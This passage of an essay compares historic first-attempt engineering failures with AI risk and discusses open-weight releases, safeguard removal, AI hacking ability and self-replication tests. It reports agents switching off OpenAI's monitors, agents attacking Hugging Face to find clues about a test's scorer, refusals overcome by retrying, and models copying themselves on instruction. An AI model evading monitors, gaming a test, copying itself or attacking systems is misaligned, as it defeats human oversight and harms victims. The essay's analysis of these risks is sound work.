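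The new instructions had overwritten the ones that pointed the Viking 1 lander's antenna. By then the lander was sending its data straight to Earth (Green, *Viking 1 shuts down*), not through an orbiter, as Yudkowsky says. Either way, engineers could no longer send the correction. They tried for months to contact the lander, then concluded that they probably wouldn't reach it again (JPL, *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, 1983).

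NASA made a very similar mistake in 2006. Scientific American reported that an update to Mars Global Surveyor put information about its antenna in the wrong part of its memory and altered the limits on its solar panels. Months later, the probe tried to turn a panel too far and ended up in a position that overheated a battery. It wrongly registered the heat as a full charge, stopped charging the battery and lost power.

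Neither loss was a failed first attempt. Viking 1 was the first lander to work properly on Mars, so any sensible count would include it among the successes. Yudkowsky uses its loss to warn people who plan to fix a superintelligence after launch that their plan depends on the repair mechanism surviving. In October 2026, agents switched off OpenAI's monitors, which suggests that this is a practical worry.

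Mars Observer is a better example of a mission that failed before it began its main work. On 21 August 1993, after an 11-month flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, the probe began to pressurise its fuel tanks. This involved opening valves with small explosive charges, so it first switched off its transmitter to protect it from the shock. The signal should have returned after 14 minutes but never did.

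NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes an investigation with no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure. The board worked through about 60 possible faults and eliminated those that didn't fit. It thought the most probable cause, which it could not prove, went like this:

1. During the long flight, oxidiser (the chemical that makes the fuel burn) leaked backwards through valves meant to hold it and condensed in a cold pipe.
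2. When the tanks were due to be pressurised, helium pushed it into a pipe containing fuel.
3. The two burn on contact, and the heat and pressure burst the pipe.
4. Escaping helium set the probe spinning too fast to recover.

Tests after the loss showed that one or two grams could have leaked even if the valves were working normally. The board calculated that 20 milligrams could release enough heat to make a centimetre of the pipe lose nearly all its strength. But when engineers mixed the chemicals in similar pipes, most trials produced no surge in pressure.

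The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, so the valves only had to hold for that long. AIP reported that managers postponed the step until the probe neared Mars because other spacecraft had had problems after pressurising early. If the board was right, a precaution based on those earlier problems helped cause this failure. The board also criticised NASA for relying too much on a design inherited from Earth-orbiting satellites.

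Yudkowsky says the explosion happened when the engine restarted, but contact ended 68 hours before the engine was due to fire. More broadly, he claims that tests on Earth could not have faithfully reproduced eleven months in space. They could not have reproduced the weightlessness, which the board thought probably mattered. But engineers found the leak on Earth, using ordinary valves in an ordinary laboratory, once someone thought to look for it. The case is stronger evidence that people overlook the right test than that no such test exists.

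Even the rescue attempt had this problem. In September 1993, engineers sent commands to turn on a small separate beacon on the probe, while radio astronomers in America and Britain listened for it. The engineers had already commanded the probe to enter a protective mode in which the beacon couldn't work, and nobody realised this until the board was writing its report.

### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl also exploded after years of use, under conditions its operators hadn't tried before. On 26 April 1986 they were running a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would take about a minute to start, and engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could power the cooling pumps until then as it slowed down.

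Before the test, the reactor's power fell much lower than planned. To raise it, operators withdrew most of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. This made two features of the reactor's design especially dangerous. Its cooling water also absorbed neutrons, so when water boiled away the reaction sped up, which boiled more water. And the rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. As a rod started to go in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, and the reaction there sped up for a few seconds.

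When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, nearly all the rods started to go in at once. The power surged, and the reactor blew apart within seconds. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the graphite at another plant in 1983, but they hadn't corrected it or made sure operators understood the danger.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky credits the Soviet engineers at Chernobyl with having a written theory of why the reactor shouldn't explode and handbooks in the control room, and he doubts that AI companies have anything as good. He writes that the design "almost worked", because reactors of that type ran for many years before one exploded. Chernobyl is good evidence that a self-reinforcing process can move too fast for its operators to control, but much weaker evidence about how often new reactors fail. The world's first reactor,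 built at the University of Chicago in 1942, worked on the first attempt and hurt nobody.

### Apollo 11

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first attempt because NASA had already tried nearly all of the journey. Air & Space Magazine calls the earlier two-man Gemini flights Apollo's proving ground, where astronauts learned to work outside a spacecraft and lived in one for two weeks, twice the expected length of a trip to the Moon. After a fatal fire in 1967, NASA made 125 changes to the design and safety of the Apollo capsule, according to PMI, the project managers' association.

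New Space Economy credits the four flights before Apollo 11 with making the landing achievable. Each added something new:

| Flight | What the crew tried |
|---|---|
| Apollo 7, October 1968 | The redesigned capsule, in orbit around the Earth |
| Apollo 8, December 1968 | The journey to the Moon and back |
| Apollo 9, March 1969 | The lunar lander, in orbit around the Earth |
| Apollo 10, May 1969 | The lander near the Moon, down to about 15 kilometres above the surface |

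Only the final descent, the landing and the takeoff from the Moon were left for Apollo 11 to try for the first time, and robotic landers had already shown that the ground would bear a spacecraft's weight. During the descent, the lander's computer raised alarms that neither astronaut recognised. Controllers in Houston knew the landing could continue because they had mishandled a similar alarm in a simulation earlier that month and had since worked out which alarms were harmless.

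Apollo 13 was meant to be the third landing, but it had to turn back after an oxygen tank exploded. A later attempt can be more dangerous than the first if it triggers a fault that nobody has found. Apollo 11 was safer than it might have been because it contained few new steps, and the people responsible knew which steps those were.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15, because they had misjudged the lithium in the fuel. Lithium-6 produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium makes the bomb burn well. But most of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would contribute almost nothing. The fast neutrons in the explosion broke it up too, which produced more tritium and released more neutrons.

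Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers were among the best nuclear physicists in the world, and they had tested a large hydrogen bomb in 1952, but with a different fuel. Most failed first attempts fall short of what people wanted, but this one did harm because the bomb was far more powerful than planned. The example is uncomfortable for AI because an unexpectedly capable system might look like good news.

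### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists working on the first atomic bomb also had to consider a failure that would have ended life on Earth. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Edward Teller wondered whether the heat might start nuclear fusion in the air. He took the question to Hans Bethe and other colleagues, and they concluded that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full reasoning in a secret report in August 1946, but by then three atomic bombs had exploded during the war and two more in tests.

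Their argument compares two rates. If air gets hot enough, nitrogen nuclei collide so hard that some of them fuse and release energy, which heats the air further. But hot air also loses energy. The nuclei pass some of theirs to electrons, the electrons give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so the three physicists calculated a safety factor:

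safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

A safety factor above 1 means that the fire goes out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed the worst case, in which every collision where two nuclei touched would cause a reaction, each reaction would release as much energy as any of the likely ones could, and none of this energy would leak away from where it was needed. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature.

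The safety factor fell as low as 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an exploding atomic bomb. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, the electrons would lose more energy by colliding with light, and the reaction would die out.

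The report ended less confidently than it began. It could not rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had admitted in 1945 that the first test was riskier than later ones, since the physicists had extrapolated further from what they knew. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, repeated the analysis with better data and found that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Even if the oceans contained twenty times as much deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, igniting them would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons.

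The physicists could settle the question about the atmosphere by calculation because they only had to show that one quantity stayed larger than another, not predict exactly what would happen. Where they didn't know a value, they could use the most dangerous one that physics allowed. The Castle Bravo designers came from the same community and used much the same physics, but they were making a best estimate, and they left out a reaction. A similar omission could have made the atmospheric calculation wrong too, although its pessimistic assumptions left room for some errors.

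### Which cases resemble AI

The choice of reference class can determine the answer before anyone has looked at AI. If the class is new rockets or Mars probes, first attempts fail about half the time. None of the inventions that physicists feared might destroy the world has done so, but that list has the same survivorship bias as LeCun's.

Rocket failure rates are also the wrong measure of AI risk, because they show how often experts overlook something important but not how often the oversight is deadly. Almost any serious fault will stop a rocket from reaching orbit, and most of these failures hurt nobody. An AI system with a serious fault would usually just be useless. To disempower humanity, it would have to work extremely well while pursuing the wrong goal.

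Yudkowsky and Soares can accept most of this, because their case doesn't depend on what percentage of difficult projects work on the first attempt. *A Cursed Problem*, the online supplement to chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the difficulty of alignment to "various basic features of the problem", and treats how informative the historical comparisons are as a question to discuss. Those features matter more than the number of successes, so each comparison has to be judged by how far the historical project shared them.

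| Case | Theory available beforehand | Rehearsal | Opponent that adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Observer | Good, but nobody applied it to the leaking valves | Tests of parts, and experience with other spacecraft | None |
| Chernobyl | Good, and some engineers knew of the flaw | Years of operation, mostly in safer conditions | None |
| Apollo 11 | Good | Nearly every stage | None |
| Castle Bravo | Good, except for one reaction | A bomb with a different fuel | None |
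| Igniting the atmosphere | Enough to set a limit | Impossible at full scale | None |
| Superintelligence | Very little about how a system acquires goals | Extensive, but on weaker systems | Possibly the system itself |

Yudkowsky argues in his 2026 essay that the engineering record makes AI look more likely to succeed than it is. He says serious engineers succeed fairly often because they take on only projects that, according to established science, should work if nothing surprising happens. He says an aerospace engineer would refuse to use the same careful methods to design a contagious virus that stops people ageing, because nobody knows what such a virus would look like. He puts superintelligence in the same category. If he is right, the 50 per cent success rate of new rockets is far too optimistic an estimate for AI, because it comes from projects that people had already judged feasible.

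This is a good answer to anyone who finds the launch record comforting. It also means that the record can't establish his pessimism, which now depends on the claim that people understand AI too poorly to align it. To support this, he compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes but little idea why they worked. But alchemists never made gold, whereas AI developers have made systems that work. He mentions nineteenth-century metallurgy as a politer comparison, and it seems a closer one. Metallurgists produced useful alloys without understanding their crystal structure, by trying things and keeping records. Their success is little reassurance about a first critical try, however, because they could fail many times and try again.

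One reader of the essay cited Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The reader argued that nothing is truly unique and that forecasters do better when they learn from similar cases, so anyone who says that one future step will differ completely from all the previous ones has to show why. The reader also asked whether safety researchers at AI companies find that they can learn a great deal from one model to the next. Another reader couldn't see how building a mind smarter than humanity would be less of a first attempt than building a Mars rover. Both can be right, because past models are the best available reference class for the next model but become a worse one as that model gets closer to being able to take over.

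AI developers can do what the physicists of 1946 did and look for a limit instead of a prediction. They don't need to know a system's goals if they can show that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever those goals are. This may be enough for weak systems, but it can't work at the first critical try, which by definition involves a system that has that ability.

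## What cannot be taken back once AI is released

Evidence that a system is too weak to do serious harm applies only to the system as tested. If the developer publishes the system, strangers can retrain it, attach it to other software and run it for as long as they like. This loss of control is one of the worries people express with the genie comparison.

### The wish and the bottle

In the proverb, the genie is out of the bottle and nobody can put it back. The genie has a second meaning, from the many stories in which it grants a wish exactly as stated and the wish goes wrong, much as King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold and then his dinner does. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, used both meanings in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

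Schneier describes OpenAI as wishing for high scores on a hacking test and the agents as trying to steal the answers. In fact, the agents were mainly after clues about the scorer. OpenAI can tell its next agents that stealing doesn't count, but Schneier thinks goals stated in human language always leave something out, so there will always be another bad way to grant the wish. The escaped genie in his title is the ability to carry out such attacks. He believes too many models now have this ability for anyone to control it.

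Either problem can occur without the other. If a model misreads its instructions but runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off. A published model might follow every instruction perfectly, which would make it more useful to a criminal. Better training helps a model follow instructions correctly, but it does little to stop a criminal from giving it harmful ones.

The most famous escaped genie went back into its jar. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman pulls up a jar bearing Solomon's seal and lets out a jinni who intends to kill him. The fisherman says he can't believe that anyone so huge fitted into such a small jar. The jinni climbs back in to prove that he fits, and the fisherman puts the stopper on. The fisherman opens the jar again after the jinni swears not to harm him, and the jinni keeps his word and leads him to a fortune.

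The fisherman could trick the jinni back into the jar because there was only one jinni and he still had the jar. Whether anyone can undo an AI release also depends on what got out, which may be a model's weights, a running system or a piece of knowledge, and on who still controls it.

### Published weights

A model's weights are a computer file, and every copy works as well as the original. If the developer deletes the original, the downloaded copies still work, and nobody has a full list of who holds one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models "come with no undo button." Licences seldom prevent misuse. The paper cites allegations that people had used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

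A developer who hosts a model keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes how hosting a model differs from publishing its weights. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, block users, strengthen the safeguards when someone finds a way round them, and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently.

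In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone in the world. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department had told the company it needed a licence before any foreigner could use them, even inside the United States, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could also switch the models back on, and Fable 5 was evidently available again by the time Schneier wrote his essay, because he complained that it wouldn't edit it. If the models' weights had been published, nobody could have carried out such an order. Customers who had relied on the two models may have concluded, however, that it is safer to depend on a model nobody can take away.

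Even a developer that hosts its model may be unable to recall everything. Thieves might steal the weights, and a rival can train a smaller model to imitate the hosted one, a practice known as distillation. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), fear of distillation is partly why leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models.

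### Safeguards that survive modification

Since nobody can recall a published model, researchers have tried to build safeguards that stay in it whatever its users do. Most developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can usually train the refusals away at little cost. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of these are versions of gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI published in 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and the usual tests may not reveal the change.

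A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about biological threats from the text they trained their models on. It was much harder to teach these models the missing material later than to restore it in models that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it. Removing the material didn't noticeably reduce the models' other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it with a question.

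*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that a safeguard can slow people down after release, but it is weaker evidence about determined people, who can work on a published model for as long as they want. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum essay, offers a guess that this kind of filtering might cut the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three. Filtering is less suited to preventing hacking, because attacking a program and repairing it require largely the same knowledge.

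In 2026 AISI concluded that no current approach guarantees the safety of an open model, though several together could reduce the risk. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, but it did not keep refusing when the testers tried again.

A developer who tests a model before publishing it also can't foresee everything people will do with it. Schneier points out that an agent's performance depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to tools and coordinates its work. People keep improving harnesses, so a model that was harmless in tests at its release may be able to do more a year later with the same weights.

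### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest models have so far been closed, and open ones have reached similar abilities some months later. This delay gives people time to prepare. If a closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders can use it to find and repair such flaws before anyone can download an equivalent open model.

AISI measured the delay by comparing the release dates of open and closed models that scored about the same. One set of 70 tasks tested separate hacking skills, at levels from a novice with some technical background to an expert. AISI also used simulated company networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models were GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

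Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, made similar comparisons with its own indexes, which combine the results of many tests.

| Measured by | Ability | How far the best open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Separate hacking skills | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, 2026 | Whole simulated attacks | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2), over 7 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
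| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures suggest a delay of roughly half a year for hacking, but don't clearly show whether it is shrinking. AISI found that the delay had narrowed since 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range, but the two organisations used different tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A company can train its models on questions like those in a public test, which would make an open model look closer to the best closed ones than it is.

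AISI also notes that it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its simulated networks have no active defenders, which makes attacks easier. AISI warns that the results don't show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that were unusually large advances in April 2026.

Price affects who can use these abilities. A long attempt at one of the simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts would make up for some of its lower ability on tasks where one success is enough, but not on a task it can never do.

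### The case for publishing anyway

People can accept all of this and still support open weights. A business or hospital can run an open model on its own computers, without sending private data to another company, and can adapt it to its work. The provider can't suddenly change the model or withdraw it. Several companies can host the same model and compete on price, which the Manhattan Institute says is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. Researchers can look inside an open model, and some of AISI's own safety research needs that access.

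There is also a political argument for open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares people who own their AI to free yeomen, and people who depend on a few companies to serfs. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred others signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic didn't sign it but opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, a condition that may exclude more models as they improve.

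Supporters often judge a particular release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could do without it. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, publishing another changes little, and withholding it deprives honest users for almost no gain in safety. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss. It trained the model to do harmful tasks, tested it and decided that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available.

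This is the right comparison for a single decision, but the baseline moves every time someone publishes a model. Suppose each new model adds 5 per cent to the risk from the models before it, and everyone considers 5 per cent too small to matter. After 15 releases the risk will have doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1), though no model was much riskier than the last. Developers who noticed this could bring the risk back down by withdrawing a few hosted models, but they can't withdraw published weights, so the baseline can only rise. Özcan and colleagues also object that each company sets the baseline for itself. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without releasing comparable safety tests.

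*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes a more surprising case for openness, because its author guesses that publishing models that could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most years would have none of these deaths. The average comes from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. A 0.1 per cent chance would give 30,000 deaths a year, so an average of 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.3 per cent, or some pandemics worse than Covid.

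The author still thinks that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to make AI safer and the public would see what AI can do. Both could reduce the chance of an AI takeover, which the author puts at about 30 per cent. A hundred thousand people are about one in 80,000 of the world's population, so if publishing cut the chance of everyone dying by even that much each year, it would save as many lives on average as it took.

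With stakes like these, the conclusion depends on a tiny effect that nobody can measure. The effect could also go the other way, because the author admits that publishing might help outsiders build more powerful AI. A reader in the discussion also doubted the benefit to research, because safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, companies could publish small models and keep the large ones closed. The author doesn't campaign for publication, and thinks it would probably become harmful once models could considerably speed up AI research, spread and sustain themselves without human help, or speed up research into new biological weapons.

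### A system that copies itself

An AI system might also get out without anyone publishing it, by copying itself to computers that its owner doesn't control. It would need a copy of its own weights, a powerful enough computer, and the money or stolen access to use that computer. It would then have to install the copy, start it and keep it running while people tried to find it. If the model is open, getting the weights is easy because anyone can download them.

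OpenAI's agents didn't need to do any of this to attack Hugging Face. The models directing them were still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the agents by switching those models off. An agent can do a lot of damage on other people's machines even if it can't keep itself running there.

Researchers at AISI built *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) to test the separate steps a model would need to copy itself. Its 20 groups of tasks cover getting money and computing power, extracting model weights, installing copies, and keeping those copies running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a success rate above 50 per cent in 15 groups when allowed ten attempts at each task, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent computers and extract weights from lightly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks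 and keeping copies running reliably. The researchers concluded that none of the models was a credible threat.

Later models did better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put success on its self-replication tests at about 5 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2025. The tests were simplified versions of single steps, and a real escape would require a system to complete several steps in a row unnoticed, so 60 per cent is not the chance that a model would escape. If a system needed five independent steps and succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all five only 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Being able to retry failed steps unnoticed would raise that chance, and setting off an alarm would lower it.

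The tests also measured whether models could copy themselves when asked, which is different from whether they would try unprompted. AISI had seen no model do so spontaneously. A Chinese experiment is easy to misread in the same way. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan and colleagues (2024) told two open models to copy themselves, and the models succeeded in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. The title makes this sound like an escape, but the models already had access to their own files and nobody was trying to stop them.

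AISI judged in 2025 that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in the real world. That judgement now needs checking, because a system trying to survive could use the same skills that OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

To undo an escape, people would have to find and stop every copy. The size of the strongest models would currently make this easier. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.4 terabytes even when each parameter is stored in half a byte. Running it requires a rack of expensive processors, which someone owns, powers and can inspect. But this may not last, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the best models of the day within a year or so.

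The history of computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, is a reason not to expect a complete clean-up. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the Conficker worm exploited before the worm appeared in 2008, yet people were still finding infected machines more than ten years later. Conficker survived on neglected computers, and most of its victims could recover. An AI system that could rewrite itself to avoid detection would be harder to remove, though it would use far more computing power and be easier to notice.

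### Knowledge

People can lose knowledge, though it might seem the hardest thing to take back because they carry it in their heads. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that this could happen to nuclear weapons. They interviewed American weapon designers and found that much of the work depended on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from experienced colleagues and can't fully write down. If countries stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, the people with this knowledge would retire and die. Everyone would still know that a bomb was possible, but later designers would have to reinvent it.

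The history of the bomb gives them some support. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its copy until August 1949. Britain began its own programme in 1947 and needed more than five years, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war. Both countries spent much of that time producing plutonium, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

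In the 2000s, American engineers needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in an ageing warhead. The original factory was gone, few of its staff remained and their records were incomplete. New batches failed until the engineers discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity nobody had known was important.

An American experiment in the 1960s suggests a limit to the argument. The Livermore laboratory hired a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. But they didn't have to build the bomb, which would have required uranium or plutonium, materials that governments guard. So even after dangerous knowledge has spread, people can prevent its use if using it requires an ingredient they can control.

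Copying an AI model's weights copies everything the model learned, whereas a weapon designer takes years to pass on part of their tacit knowledge. But a company that publishes weights usually withholds the training data and much of the know-how used to produce them. People who download the model can use and adapt it, but they can't easily build its successor.

Michael Nielsen worries that AI will remove the protection that tacit knowledge now gives. In his talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. He doesn't know of one, but the same understanding of nature produces both medicines and weapons, and he expects a superintelligence to quickly discover what might have taken people centuries. He thinks alignment wouldn't solve this, because some armies and open-source groups will want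 systems without limits. The biologist Kevin Esvelt had already found that retraining an open model for a few hundred dollars made it much more helpful to someone seeking dangerous pathogens.

Nielsen uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to show that some people would want such a recipe. It had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them educated and some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people and harmed thousands, but even with money and educated members they fell far short of what they had hoped. A patient AI adviser could supply some of the competence such a group lacks. AISI found in 2025 that models were getting better at helping people while they do laboratory work, which is where tacit knowledge matters most.

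Nielsen considers the best sceptical reply to be that society doesn't rely on AI systems to refuse harmful requests. It can screen DNA orders, control equipment, use the police and intelligence services, and use AI to help with all of this. People have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, for example by banning the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nielsen agrees that this works in the short term but doubts that institutions could keep up with a superintelligence. His argument is sound if new weapons arrive in sudden jumps and need only ordinary materials. He gives reasons to take that possibility seriously, but nobody has shown that such a weapon exists.

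Scientists have sometimes held back before dangerous knowledge existed. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules the following year.

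The moratorium lasted seven months and gave scientists time to work out precautions. It covered a few kinds of experiment that few laboratories could do. Little money was at stake yet, and everyone expected the pause to end. The feared dangers also turned out to be smaller than many people had thought, so the episode doesn't show whether scientists would give up something both dangerous and very profitable. Nielsen describes a more recent case, in which researchers working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, concluded that human immune systems might not recognise them. Many publicly abandoned the work, intending more than a pause, before anyone had made such bacteria.

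### Whether control is futile

In Foreign Policy, Schneier draws the much broader conclusion that the spread of AI makes all attempts at control futile, including limits on who may use a model, export controls, compulsory off switches and pauses in research. Most apply in only one country, and most can't reach a model running on somebody's own computer. He wants a global agreement but doesn't expect one, so he thinks the United States should stop discouraging its companies from offering models with strong hacking abilities, because defenders need them.

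His best evidence is Hugging Face's experience. When the company tried to use AI to analyse the attack, the leading American models refused because of their restrictions on hacking, so it used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model. The controls that had failed to stop the attack also hindered the defence. Schneier also reports that a Czech company, Aisle, reproduced Mythos's results in finding software flaws with a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness.

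His claim that Kimi K3's performance rivals that of its American competitors is weaker. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested its hacking ability, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best recent models. CAISI had said much the same about GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 was the strongest open model yet at these tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. Its developer, Moonshot AI, has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

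Schneier accepts that American companies may be a few months ahead, but treats that lead as almost nothing. Whether he is right depends on what defenders can do in those months. A browser maker might use a restricted model to find and repair hundreds of flaws in six months, but a hospital may need longer than that to update its machines. The main disagreement in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* is also about what defenders can do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.

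Repairs can help attackers for a while. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, another open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, which revealed the flaws. Giving defenders better AI therefore helps only if they also deliver repairs faster.

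Schneier's argument is about hacking, but some of the measures he rejects, such as pauses in research, are meant for other dangers too. Software makers can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but nobody can do the same for people's immune systems. A control that delays an open model by six months may therefore be more useful against biological weapons than against hackers, even if it is equally easy to get around in both cases.

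He also concludes that because one model has been released, all later ones will be. Nobody can recall Kimi K3, but a company still has to spend a great deal of money to train the next model, and somebody has to decide to publish it. People can still influence both decisions, and they give up that influence if they assume that every later model will be released too.

Schneier's supporters reply, with good reason, that the pattern matters more than any single release. Open models have followed closed ones for years, and several companies in different countries publish them. If one country forbids publication, developers elsewhere gain customers. Each open model also makes the next one easier to build, because others can copy its design and train on its output. If the pattern continues, everyone will have access to whatever the best closed model can do today within about a year, and governments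 that don't plan for this will be unprepared.

However, the pattern depends on a small number of companies, and the Chinese government has already considered interfering with it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules of October 2026 that would restrict exports of China's most advanced AI technology, including models with at least two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is above that threshold. The draft was open for public consultation until 15 November and would still let foreigners use certain Chinese AI services online. China may be more interested in protecting its technology than in the world's safety, but if it stopped exporting its strongest models, later open models could fall further behind. A control can have an effect without a worldwide agreement if the country that adopts it makes most of the leading open models.

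*Open Questions On Open Weights* recommends waiting. Its author expects governments to ignore warnings and then act quickly after the first serious incident, so campaigning for a ban in advance would waste effort. The author argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that a small attack will cause enough alarm to bring in strict rules. The author makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

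The plan accounts for the politics, and it works if the models already published are no more dangerous than the one that causes the alarm. A ban could stop later releases, but the model used in the first attack would still be on thousands of computers, along with any stronger ones published before anybody noticed. The author also admits that AI might improve so fast that a large attack becomes possible before anyone attempts a small one. Waiting is therefore safest where attacks are frequent, as in hacking, and most dangerous where they are rare and the first one could kill millions.

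## How irreversible loss changes the calculation of risk

Waiting for a first disaster before acting makes sense only if people can survive it. Gamblers and insurers use the word "ruin" for a loss that makes further attempts impossible. Such a loss doesn't average out as ordinary losses do.

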